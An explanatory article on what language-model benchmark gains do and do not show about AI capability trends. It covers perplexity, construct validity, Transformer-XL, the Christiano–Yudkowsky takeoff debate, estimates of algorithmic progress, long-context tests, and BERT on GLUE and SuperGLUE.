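# Reading language-model benchmark gains as evidence of where AI capabilities are heading

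## What a benchmark gain is and what people infer from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. A benchmark gain is the amount by which a newer model outscores an older one on the same tasks. By itself, a gain describes only those two models on those tasks, but researchers, companies and governments also treat gains as evidence about a capability trajectory, meaning how the abilities of AI systems change over time, including in the future. Whether that inference is sound depends on how the models achieved their scores and on assumptions that people rarely write down.

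### From text to a score

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model gives "blue" or "clear" a fair probability as the next word and "refrigerator" almost none. To produce text, the software draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the result. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Chat models such as GPT and Claude predict a word using only the words before it, while a bidirectional model such as BERT uses the words on both sides.

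Developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, they have it predict each next word in a vast body of text and repeatedly adjust its weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) to give the actual next word a higher probability. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", or instructions paired with good responses.

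In few-shot testing, the tester puts a few solved examples into the model's input before the unsolved question, without changing the model's weights. In *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show an input with two answered multiple-choice questions on computer science and a third unanswered one. They add that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's results, so the examples seem to work mainly by conveying the task and the format of the answer. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, may have trained on thousands of examples of the task. If a table mixes few-shot and fine-tuned scores, the gaps between them reflect differences in training method as much as differences between the models.

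*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a benchmark as having four components: a problem to solve, a standard dataset with one part for training and another for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. On a multiple-choice test, the tester takes the answer letter to which the model gives the highest probability, marks it 1 or 0 against the key, and averages the marks. The average doesn't show which questions a model failed, so two models that score 80% may have failed quite different ones. It also reflects some luck. With a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so a new set of similar questions could easily move the same model's score by two points.

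### Loss and perplexity

Researchers can also score a model with no questions at all, by measuring how well it predicts text that it has not seen before. Loss is the average penalty that the model pays for the probability it gave to each word that actually occurred. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability: zero for a word to which the model gave probability 1, and larger without limit as the probability approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ:

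loss = −(1/n) × [ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

perplexity = exp(loss)

The term p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability that the model gave to the second word after the first. Suppose that a model reads "The kettle is boiling" and gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| kettle | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
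| boiling | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The mean of the last column, 2.07, is the loss, and its exponential, about 8, is the perplexity. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words each time. If a better model gives "kettle" a probability of 0.02, the loss falls to 1.90 and the perplexity to 6.7. Both fall by the same amount if "kettle" stays at 0.01 and the probability of "is" rises from 0.50 to 1, so the perplexity doesn't show whether the model got better at predicting what people boil or at grammar.

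Perplexity is easiest to understand as a number of options in a toy language of Jurafsky and Martin's, which has three words, all of them colours. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". On real newspaper text, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the previous word and 109 for one that uses the previous two. More context improves prediction, which made perplexity a natural measure for Transformer-XL, a 2019 model designed to use longer stretches of text.

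Two perplexities are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies. A lower perplexity usually accompanies better results in translation or speech recognition but does not guarantee them, so Jurafsky and Martin advise researchers to confirm a gain on a real task where they can.

### Where scores mislead

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It inflates scores because the model can reproduce material from its training. It is hard to rule out for models trained on much of the internet. A milder problem can arise even without leaked test data, when developers run the same test many times and keep whatever changes raise the score, gradually fitting the model to that test.

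*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the ceiling and too close to tell apart statistically. If the scores are that close but well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. The definition of saturation does not depend on human-level performance, since models can pass the human score and still differ from one another.

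Akhtar and colleagues test how close the top models are by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. If those scores are 92% and 90% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the textbook standard error is 1.3 points. The gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that statisticians usually require. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating their comparison, Akhtar and colleagues count 1,000 questions as about 32 (the square root), which raises the standard error to about 7 points. With either standard error, flat top scores on such a benchmark are poor evidence that models have stopped improving.

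Equal gains in a benchmark score may also reflect unequal gains in ability. The percentage is a sound count of correct answers, but as a measure of ability it may be only ordinal, giving an order like finishing places in a race. The step from 50% to 60% may consist of easy questions and the step from 85% to 95% of very hard ones. Anyone who says that progress "sped up" because this year's gain was twice last year's is treating the percentage as an interval scale, on which equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius.

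Models' rankings on a benchmark tend to be more stable than their scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the picture-recognition benchmark ImageNet with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. That stability is more useful for choosing between two models than for drawing a trend line. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a different unit, the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

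Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, treats it as especially important for abstract abilities such as "reasoning", which nobody can observe directly. The idea comes from psychological testing, where Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) described two ways for a test to go wrong. A test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the ability, or it can pick up something irrelevant. For example, pupils who already know the passage in a reading-comprehension test may get marks that are too high, and contamination can inflate a language model's score in much the same way.

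### From score to forecast in five steps

Messick treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turns this into a procedure, which is to write out the claim as an argument, with every inference and assumption between the test responses and the conclusion, and then judge how plausible each one is. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the same idea as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M together with assumptions A implies an interpretation I. They borrow Kane's comparison of the argument to a bridge, in which one failing span can bring down the inference even if the others are sound.

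Philosophers call this the inferential account of validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares it with two rivals. On Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the ability really exists and causes the differences in score, which is hard to establish for "reasoning" in a language model. On the nomological account of Cronbach and Meehl, an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities, and researchers check whether test scores correlate as this network of relations predicts. Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because the inferential one gives researchers little help in defining "reasoning". His objection is fair when a claim names an ability. But a forecast from a benchmark is a series of different kinds of claims, only some of which name an ability, and Kane's procedure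 is better for finding the weak one.

Written out in his manner, the inference from a benchmark gain to the future of AI has five steps.

1. The score rose because performance on the tasks rose. This assumes the same marking rule as before, questions that are new to the model, and enough of them to outweigh luck. A pupil's spelling mark goes from 14 to 19 out of 20 in the week when the teacher, short of time, dictates the previous week's list again. On twenty new words he would still get 14.

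2. The ability in the test's name rose. Here the assumption is construct validity. A learner driver lifts her mark in the theory test from 60% to 95% by memorising road signs and stopping distances, and she still stalls at every junction.

3. Other abilities rose with it. Among people, psychologists do find that someone who reasons well tends to have a good working memory too, and Freiesleben warns that readers carry such expectations over to language models, where the pattern may be different. Even in people it says little about the effects of practice. A retired accountant who does the crossword every morning halves his solving time within a year, and he is as bad with names as ever.

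4. The rise will continue. This takes an assumption about causes (whatever drove the gain will go on growing) and another about the scale, since a percentage has to level off by 100 whatever the models do. Validity theory is of limited use at this point. Freiesleben and Zezulka analyse five kinds of inference from scores, and the one that they call extrapolation runs from one benchmark to other benchmarks, with no reference to later models. A beginner at the keyboard types 20 words a minute after one month, 40 after two and 60 after three. A straight line through these points gives 240 words a minute at the end of the year, which is a good deal faster than people talk in ordinary conversation.

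5. The rise will show in real work. Psychologists speak of criterion validity when a score goes along with an outcome outside the test, and Freiesleben gives the case of a company that picks a model to fill in tax forms by its reasoning score: somebody has to check that models with higher scores do fill in the forms better. Even then the gain may get stuck further down the line. A clinic's new receptionist books appointments twice as fast as the last one did, and patients wait as long as before, because the clinic still has one doctor.

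If one step fails, the later claims lose their support, though they may still be true. Some forecasters can also skip a step. Messick's point about subject tests implies that a history test full of difficult prose underestimates what poor readers know about history. But the difficult prose is not a flaw if the test is meant to predict success in a job that needs both history and reading. Similarly, someone who cares only about office work doesn't need to decide whether a benchmark measures "reasoning", as long as its scores have correlated with performance at office work in the past. The forecast then also assumes that this correlation will hold for a new model with different training, and that assumption should be written down.

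## Transformer-XL and long-context models

Transformer-XL, a language-model design published in January 2019 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google Brain, lets a model draw on text from well before the passage it is processing. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reported the lowest perplexities at the time on several standard datasets. People have since used records like these to argue about whether AI progress is smooth and to calculate how fast algorithms improve. Researchers needed different tests to find out whether such records also mean that models make good use of long texts.

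### Memory across segments

The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a neural network that relies on an operation called attention. For each word, the network computes how relevant every earlier word in its context window is and mixes in information from those words in proportion to their relevance. It repeats this in a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for each word, called a hidden state. The older standard was the recurrent neural network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The LSTM is the most common kind.

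Attention over a very long text needs more memory and computation than developers usually have. Early developers of transformer language models therefore cut their training text into fixed-length segments and trained the model on each one separately. A model trained this way can't learn connections longer than a segment. The cuts also fall at arbitrary points, often in the middle of a sentence, so the model has almost no context when it predicts the first few words of a segment. Dai and colleagues call this second problem context fragmentation.

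Transformer-XL keeps the hidden states of the previous segment. When it processes a new segment, attention in each layer covers the stored states as well as the new ones. Training does not adjust the stored states, which reduces the computation needed. Those states already contain information from the segment before them, so each added layer lets the model use information from one segment further back. A model with 10 layers and segments of 400 words can in theory reach back about 4,000 words.

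Storing the states also saves time in testing. To give a plain transformer as much context as possible for every prediction, the tester has to move the window forward one step at a time and recompute everything in it. Dai and colleagues found that, at a context of 3,800 characters, this took 1,874 times as long as Transformer-XL.

The stored states create a difficulty with word order. A standard transformer labels each word with its position in the segment. Once the model can see two segments, the third word of the old one and the third word of the new one have the same label, and nothing indicates which came first. Dai and colleagues replaced the positions with distances. In Transformer-XL, the attention score between word i and an earlier word j is a sum of four terms:

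score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·rᵢ₋ⱼ + u·kⱼ + v·rᵢ₋ⱼ

Here the model computes the vector qᵢ from word i and kⱼ from word j, while rᵢ₋ⱼ encodes the distance between them. The model learns the vectors u and v in training and uses the same two for all words. The first term measures how well the two words match in content. The second lets the most useful distance depend on word i, as when a pronoun refers to a nearby noun. The third gives some words more weight wherever they occur, and the fourth gives some distances more weight whatever the words are. Because the formula behind r works for any distance, a model can use a longer memory in testing than it had in training. On one dataset, Dai and colleagues trained with an attention length of 384 tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested with 1,600.

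### The records of January 2019

Google Research's blog post *Transformer-XL* compares the results with the previous records. The first three rows are perplexities. The last two are in bits per character, the loss per character using base-2 logarithms.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Previous record | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Whole Wikipedia articles | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| Penn Treebank | A small body of newspaper text | 55.3 | 54.5 |
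| One Billion Word | Single sentences in random order | 23.7 | 21.8 |
| enwik8 | Unprocessed Wikipedia text | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| text8 | Wikipedia text in lower-case letters only | 1.13 | 1.08 |

WikiText-103 has 103 million training tokens from 28,000 articles. The articles average 3,600 tokens, long enough for a model to benefit from a long memory. The fall in perplexity from 20.5 to 18.3 means that Transformer-XL gave the actual next word about 12% more probability, on a geometric average, than the previous best model did. On Penn Treebank, which has only about a million training tokens, the gain was about 1.4%. Transformer-XL's record there holds only among models that do without an extra second step of training, and Dai and colleagues list a 2017 model that reached 54.44 with one.

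Part of the improvement came from size. A Transformer-XL with 151 million parameters (weights) reached a perplexity of 24.0 on WikiText-103, compared with 33.0 for an earlier recurrent-style network of the same size. Enlarging Transformer-XL to 257 million parameters lowered its perplexity to 18.3. The previous record-holder, a transformer by Baevski and Auli (2018), scored 20.5 with 247 million parameters, so the comparison is fairly even. On enwik8, a Transformer-XL with 41 million parameters matched a plain transformer with 235 million, and Transformer-XL needed 277 million to get below 1.0 bits per character.

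It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the long memory. The One Billion Word dataset consists of shuffled sentences, so earlier text can't help the model predict the current sentence. Transformer-XL still lowered the record perplexity there from 23.7 to 21.8. Dai and colleagues then ran an ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributed, using a smaller Transformer-XL on the same dataset. Perplexity was 25.2 with the stored states and 27.1 without them. They attribute the difference to the stored states repairing context fragmentation, since the model no longer starts each segment without context.

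Transformer-XL's lower perplexity on One Billion Word can't come from better use of distant text, though someone who saw only the name "extra long" and the score would probably conclude that it did.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth trends

Two researchers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about what a series of such records implies. Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that powerful AI will probably arrive gradually, meaning that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His main reason was that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have large effects. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, and the two debated it in writing in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

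Christiano's essay had asked for historical cases in which one key insight produced a sudden advance. Yudkowsky offered several, including transformers "as the key to text prediction". He later asked whether graphs of loss against model size would jump if one added transformers to them. Christiano did not expect much of a jump, but he had only one good graph in mind, so his answer was partly a prediction about what others would find. He agreed that transformers had helped significantly on the tasks of the time, but he thought the help was modest compared with the gains from larger models and other design improvements. He also said that transformers had arrived before people began to test models on the tasks where transformers help most.

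Building on that last remark, Yudkowsky replied that a dangerous technology might begin without a big jump on existing tasks and then improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring. His broader objection was that a smooth graph is easy to find afterwards, when one knows what to plot. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year when it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark improvement. At the same growth rate, it later goes from 66 to 200 in a year and transforms society.

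Yudkowsky's own example was a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows without outside help at 1.001. Even if the factor rises smoothly, the output changes abruptly as the factor passes 1.

In the comments below the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, the forecaster Matthew Barnett posted a graph of Penn Treebank results and judged that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was only one or two years ahead of the trend. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank. He saw such a trend as a stack of S-shaped curves, each of which levels off, so that it continues only if somebody finds the next innovation in time. Another commenter expected most scores on particular tasks to move roughly in line with perplexity, with arithmetic as a possible exception.

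The tables in Dai and colleagues allow a rough check of the narrower claim about perplexity, and the result depends on the dataset. On Penn Treebank, the best perplexity without the second training step was 64.0 for models of 2016, 56.0 for those of 2017 and 55.3 for those of 2018. Transformer-XL then reached 54.5, so the series shows no jump when a transformer arrives, as Christiano expected. On WikiText-103, the best listed result improved from 37.2 in 2016 to 29.9 for a recurrent network in 2018, a reduction of 20%. Two transformers then brought it down to 18.3 by January 2019, a further reduction of 39% in about a year, which does look like a jump. A likely explanation for the difference is that Penn Treebank is too small to reveal the advantages of a new design.

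So Yudkowsky's warning about the choice of metric applies even to two datasets that measure the same thing in the same units. Still, the figures support Christiano's comparison with model size. At 151 million parameters, Transformer-XL had a perplexity 27% lower than the older network, and making Transformer-XL 1.7 times larger lowered it by another 24%. The new design was valuable, but it was worth about as much as a somewhat larger model, and the field was going to build larger models anyway.

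Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for a forecast on which they disagreed enough to learn from the result. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky put at least a 16% chance on an AI being able to win gold by the end of 2025. Christiano first put it below 4%, then raised his estimate to 8%. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which isn't much for a disagreement about the whole course of AI. Christiano had also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in one of the contests, which neither system did that year.

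### A rate of algorithmic progress

Benchmark records reflect both better algorithms and more computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by asking how much less compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) a newer algorithm needs to reach the same perplexity as an older one.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" covers more than 400 models with results on WikiText-103, its smaller relative WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. Most came from about 200 papers, and 25 were tested for the study itself. For 231 of the models, all the necessary information was available: perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. Because models from the same paper tend to be near-copies of one another, the main analysis includes at most three per paper.

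The starting point is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. The one they used comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow, respectively. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from results.

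Ho and colleagues augmented this law with time. They assumed that better algorithms make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, and that these "effective" quantities grow exponentially from year to year. With Y for the year of publication and Y₀ for a reference year, the law becomes:

L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−b(Y − Y₀))

If a and b are zero, algorithms have not improved, and only larger N or D can reduce the loss. If they are positive, a model of fixed size with a fixed amount of data gets a lower loss in each later year. The time in which the effective number of parameters doubles is T_N = (α/a) × ln 2, and for data it is T_D = (β/b) × ln 2. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

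1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data doubles every 12. Then effective compute doubles every 8 months, which means the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8 months.

Such a law can be written in many ways, so Ho and colleagues fitted around 90 variants. They judged each one by fitting it to all but one of the models and predicting the loss of the remaining model. Most variants had no E, because the data were too poor to estimate it. Their preferred variant accounted for about 91% of the variance in the held-out results and gave a halving time of 6.1 months. Pooling the estimates from different variants gave 7.5 months, which they round to 8.

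The uncertainty is large. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time in their preprint, but a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months in the NeurIPS version. A halving time of 8 months means that the same result takes 2.8 times less compute after a year, whereas 2 months means 64 times less and 22 months only 1.5 times less. Ho and colleagues doubt the fastest rates in the interval. One reason the interval is so wide is that developers usually introduced better algorithms and larger models together, so their effects are hard to separate. Results from before 2017 are also sparse, and researchers may have moved towards more favourable ways of computing perplexity.

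Ho and colleagues also examined whether transformers caused a jump in progress. When they allowed the rate of progress to change once, at the start of a chosen year, the rates before and after differed markedly for 2017 and mostly slightly for other years. They don't regard this as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they note that their test could easily miss a smaller one. In a separate analysis, they estimated that a transformer performs as well as an older design that uses 9.6 times the compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), a gain equal to nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate.

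A gain of two years from one invention is a jump by most standards. But compute budgets were doubling about every six months at the time, so developers would have obtained a 9.6-fold increase in compute within about 20 months just by spending more. A graph of the best perplexity by year doesn't separate the effect of the invention from the effect of the added spending. I think this partly explains why Christiano and Yudkowsky interpreted the same field differently.

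Extrapolation over longer periods is riskier. At the pooled rate, algorithms alone would have reduced the compute needed for a given perplexity about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and the rest to algorithms. Algorithms account for only about 7% of the improvement between the first transformer in their dataset, from 2018, and GPT-3.

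The main dispute since then is over the augmented law's assumption that a better algorithm saves roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at 8.4-fold at 10²² operations and 9.6-fold at 10²⁵, so it hardly changes when compute grows a thousandfold. They warned that real innovations may behave differently, since LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales.

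In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models and could account for less than a tenfold saving in training compute. Other innovations, which they assessed from published work, added a further saving of less than tenfold. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. By extrapolating that advantage to large models, they could account for a saving of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, most of it from the change from LSTMs to transformers.

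If algorithmic improvements save a larger share of compute in larger models, the estimate that compute needs halve every 8 months partly reflects growing budgets. A university group that trained small models throughout the period would have seen much slower progress than a company whose models grew every year. A forecaster who expects spending on compute to level off should then also expect measured algorithmic progress to slow.

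### Which words benefit from distant text

None of this establishes that models with lower perplexity use more context. Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) had earlier found that LSTMs use about 200 words of context on average. Dai and colleagues tried to measure context use directly by defining a "relative effective context length", roughly the longest context at which additional words still bring a worthwhile improvement over the best short-context model in the comparison. On the hardest tenth of predictions, this length was 900 words for Transformer-XL, 500 for the best recurrent-style network and 400 for an LSTM. On all predictions, the figures were 700, 300 and 200.

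According to the paper's summary, Transformer-XL also learns dependencies 450% longer than a plain transformer does. That figure comes from comparing 700 words, for a slightly smaller Transformer-XL, with 128 for the plain transformer. But the plain transformer was trained on segments of 128 words, so it could not have learned longer dependencies. The comparison with recurrent networks, which have no such limit, is more informative.

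The additional context helped slightly on average. When Dai and colleagues increased the attention length of a 151-million-parameter model from 300 to 640 tokens at test time, its perplexity on WikiText-103 fell about 1%, from 23.35 to 23.09. Perplexity doesn't show which words a model predicts better, so this could mean a slight improvement on all words or a large one on a few, such as the surname of someone last mentioned many paragraphs earlier.

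*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun et al., 2021) examined how well two transformers that accept up to 8,000 tokens predict individual words. One of them held the perplexity record on PG-19, a collection of books. Text more than 2,000 tokens back improved predictions for only a small set of words, such as those the model could copy from the distant passage. It didn't help on tasks in which the model had to predict a whole sentence. Distant text helped most in novels, and less in textbooks and magazines.

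For these models, a longer context mostly meant a better supply of words to copy. That is useful and can be enough to set a perplexity record, but it is much less than people usually mean when they say a model "understands" a whole book.

### Advertised and usable context

Context windows grew almost 500-fold in four years. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens in 2020, GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 in late 2023, and Google announced Gemini 1.5 with a window of a million in early 2024. The length of a window limits how much text a user can submit, but it is weak evidence of how the model uses that text.

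The first popular check of long-context models was the needle-in-a-haystack test, which the developer Greg Kamradt published in November 2023. He hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a long series of essays on other subjects and asked GPT-4 Turbo about it, varying the length of the text and the position of the sentence. The model's answers began to worsen above about 73,000 tokens, well short of the advertised 128,000. A few months later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 found such needles more than 99% of the time in texts of up to 10 million tokens.

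The test is easy, though, because the needle is unrelated to the surrounding text and the question repeats several of the needle's words. *RULER* (Hsieh et al., 2024) therefore introduced a harder set of 13 tasks. Some have several needles, or decoys that resemble the right one. In others, the model has to follow a chain of variables through the text (the first equals a number, the second equals the first, and so on) or find the most frequent words. A program generates the texts, so researchers can lengthen a task without changing anything else about it.

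RULER counted a length as usable if the model scored at least 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and nearly all did almost perfectly on the simple needle-in-a-haystack test, but only about half met the threshold at 32,000. GPT-4 fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000, and its usable length was 64,000. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a stricter one would have shortened the usable lengths.

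*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removed the words shared by the question and the needle. In one example, the text says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model can't find the answer by matching words and has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. All 13 models tested had advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half of their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the better ones, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

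These models date from around 2024, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to later ones. The order of difficulty is more likely to last. Models learned to find a literally worded fact in a long text well before they could reliably connect a paraphrased one with what they already knew. A larger context window did predict that people would be able to submit longer documents and that models would eventually find a plainly worded sentence in them, but it did not predict how well models would reason over those documents. For a forecast about checking a 300-page contract for contradictory clauses, for example, results on a similar task at that length are much better evidence than another tenfold increase in the window.

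## BERT and the GLUE tests of language understanding

BERT is a language model that Google published in October 2018, three months before Transformer-XL. Like other bidirectional models, it has no ordinary perplexity, so researchers couldn't add it to the series of perplexity records and judged it by its scores on language tasks, especially on the GLUE benchmark. Models passed the human score on GLUE about nine months after BERT appeared, and on a harder successor, SuperGLUE, by the end of 2020. People disagreed about whether these scores showed progress in understanding language in general or only on these particular datasets.

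### Training on masked words

A left-to-right model predicts each word using only the earlier ones. If its attention also covered the later words, it could copy the word it was meant to predict. Blocking attention to that word alone would not help, because in a network with many layers the hidden states of the neighbouring words already contain information about it.

In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding words in the input. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them from the rest of the text. They replaced 80% of these tokens with a blank marker. Because the marker doesn't occur in the tasks the model does later, they replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They also trained the model to tell whether one passage followed another in the original document. For each task, they then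 added a single output layer and fine-tuned all the weights on labelled examples, which took at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors.

Ordinary perplexity relies on the fact that a left-to-right model's predictions multiply to give the probability of the whole text:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A masked model predicts each word from all the others, and multiplying those predictions doesn't give the probability of the text. Suppose a language has only two possible texts, "Hong Kong" and "Costa Rica", which are equally common. A perfect left-to-right model gives "Hong" a probability of 1/2 and then "Kong" a probability of 1, so the text has a probability of 1/2 and a perplexity of about 1.4. A perfect masked model predicts either word from the other with certainty, so the product is 1 for both texts, but they can't both have a probability of 1.

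Devlin and colleagues report a "masked" perplexity, which was 3.23 for their largest model. It isn't comparable with Transformer-XL's 18.3, since filling a gap with words on both sides is much easier than predicting the next word. Masked perplexity was still useful for comparing BERT models with each other. As the researchers enlarged the model from 3 layers to 24, it fell from 5.84 to 3.23, and accuracy on a test of inference between sentences rose from 77.9% to 86.6%. But earlier models had no masked perplexity scores, so readers had to use task scores to judge how far BERT had advanced the field.

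### Nine tasks and one score

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), appeared in April 2018 and combines nine English tasks, each of which gives the model a sentence or a pair of sentences. The model has to judge, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Several tasks test natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The largest of these, MNLI, has 393,000 training examples, while another, RTE, has only 2,500. Wang and colleagues included tasks with little training data to favour models that already have general knowledge of language. The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the scores on the nine tasks.

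| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best model at launch | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT, OpenAI's left-to-right model | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | BigBird, a variant of BERT | 83.9 |
| July 2019 | XLNet, which builds on Transformer-XL | 88.4 |
| For comparison | Human annotators | 87.1 |

Only part of BERT's lead over GPT came from bidirectional training. Devlin and colleagues built a smaller BERT with 110 million parameters, the same number as GPT, and a larger one with 340 million. They averaged scores over eight of the nine tasks, leaving out one they considered faulty. GPT averaged 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger one 82.1. More than a third of the larger model's gain over GPT therefore came from size, and BERT had also trained on more text than GPT.

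To isolate the effect of direction, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right model on BERT's data, without the exercise on consecutive passages, and compared it with a bidirectional model trained in the same way. The left-to-right model scored slightly lower on MNLI (82.1% against 83.9%) and film reviews (92.1% against 92.6%). It scored much lower on recognising paraphrases in news text (77.5% against 86.5%) and marking the answer to a question in a passage (77.8 against 87.9). Direction mattered a great deal for some tasks and very little for others, which the average doesn't show.

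The human score came from Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers, showed them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test examples. They called the result a conservative estimate. The workers scored nearly nine points below BERT on Quora questions, for instance, but BERT had trained on 364,000 examples, and Nangia and Bowman struggled to write instructions that matched the official answers. When they kept only the examples on which all five workers agreed, the overall human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's only to 83.5.

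When fine-tuning was limited to 500 examples per task, BERT's GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. BERT needed far more examples than a person to reach a similar score, so equal scores did not mean an equal ability to take on a new task.

### SuperGLUE and a forecast that failed

With GLUE close to its ceiling, most of the same researchers built a replacement, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They collected about 30 task proposals, discarded those that BERT could already do well, and kept eight. These include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, choosing the more plausible cause of an event, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Their best BERT-based system scored 71.5, while humans scored 89.8.

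*SuperGLUE: A Stickier Benchmark for General-Purpose Language Understanding Systems* predicted that significant progress in closing the gap between BERT and humans would require substantive innovations in several areas, such as learning from fewer examples. The pronoun task looked hardest, since humans scored 100% and BERT scored 64.3%, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer.

A model passed the human score after about 19 months. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 89.9 on December 29, 2020, and that a combination of several such models reached 90.3 a week later. On the pronoun task, DeBERTa scored 95.9%. The model used a modified form of attention, but the paper credits its greater size for finally taking it past the human score. Even the benchmark's designers had underestimated how far larger models would get with the same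 general approach.

However, the combined DeBERTa model beat humans by only 0.5 points on average. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. The model beat humans on only three of the eight tasks, and its overall lead depended on MultiRC, a reading test on which it was 9.1 points ahead. Without that test, humans would have led by about 0.7 points.

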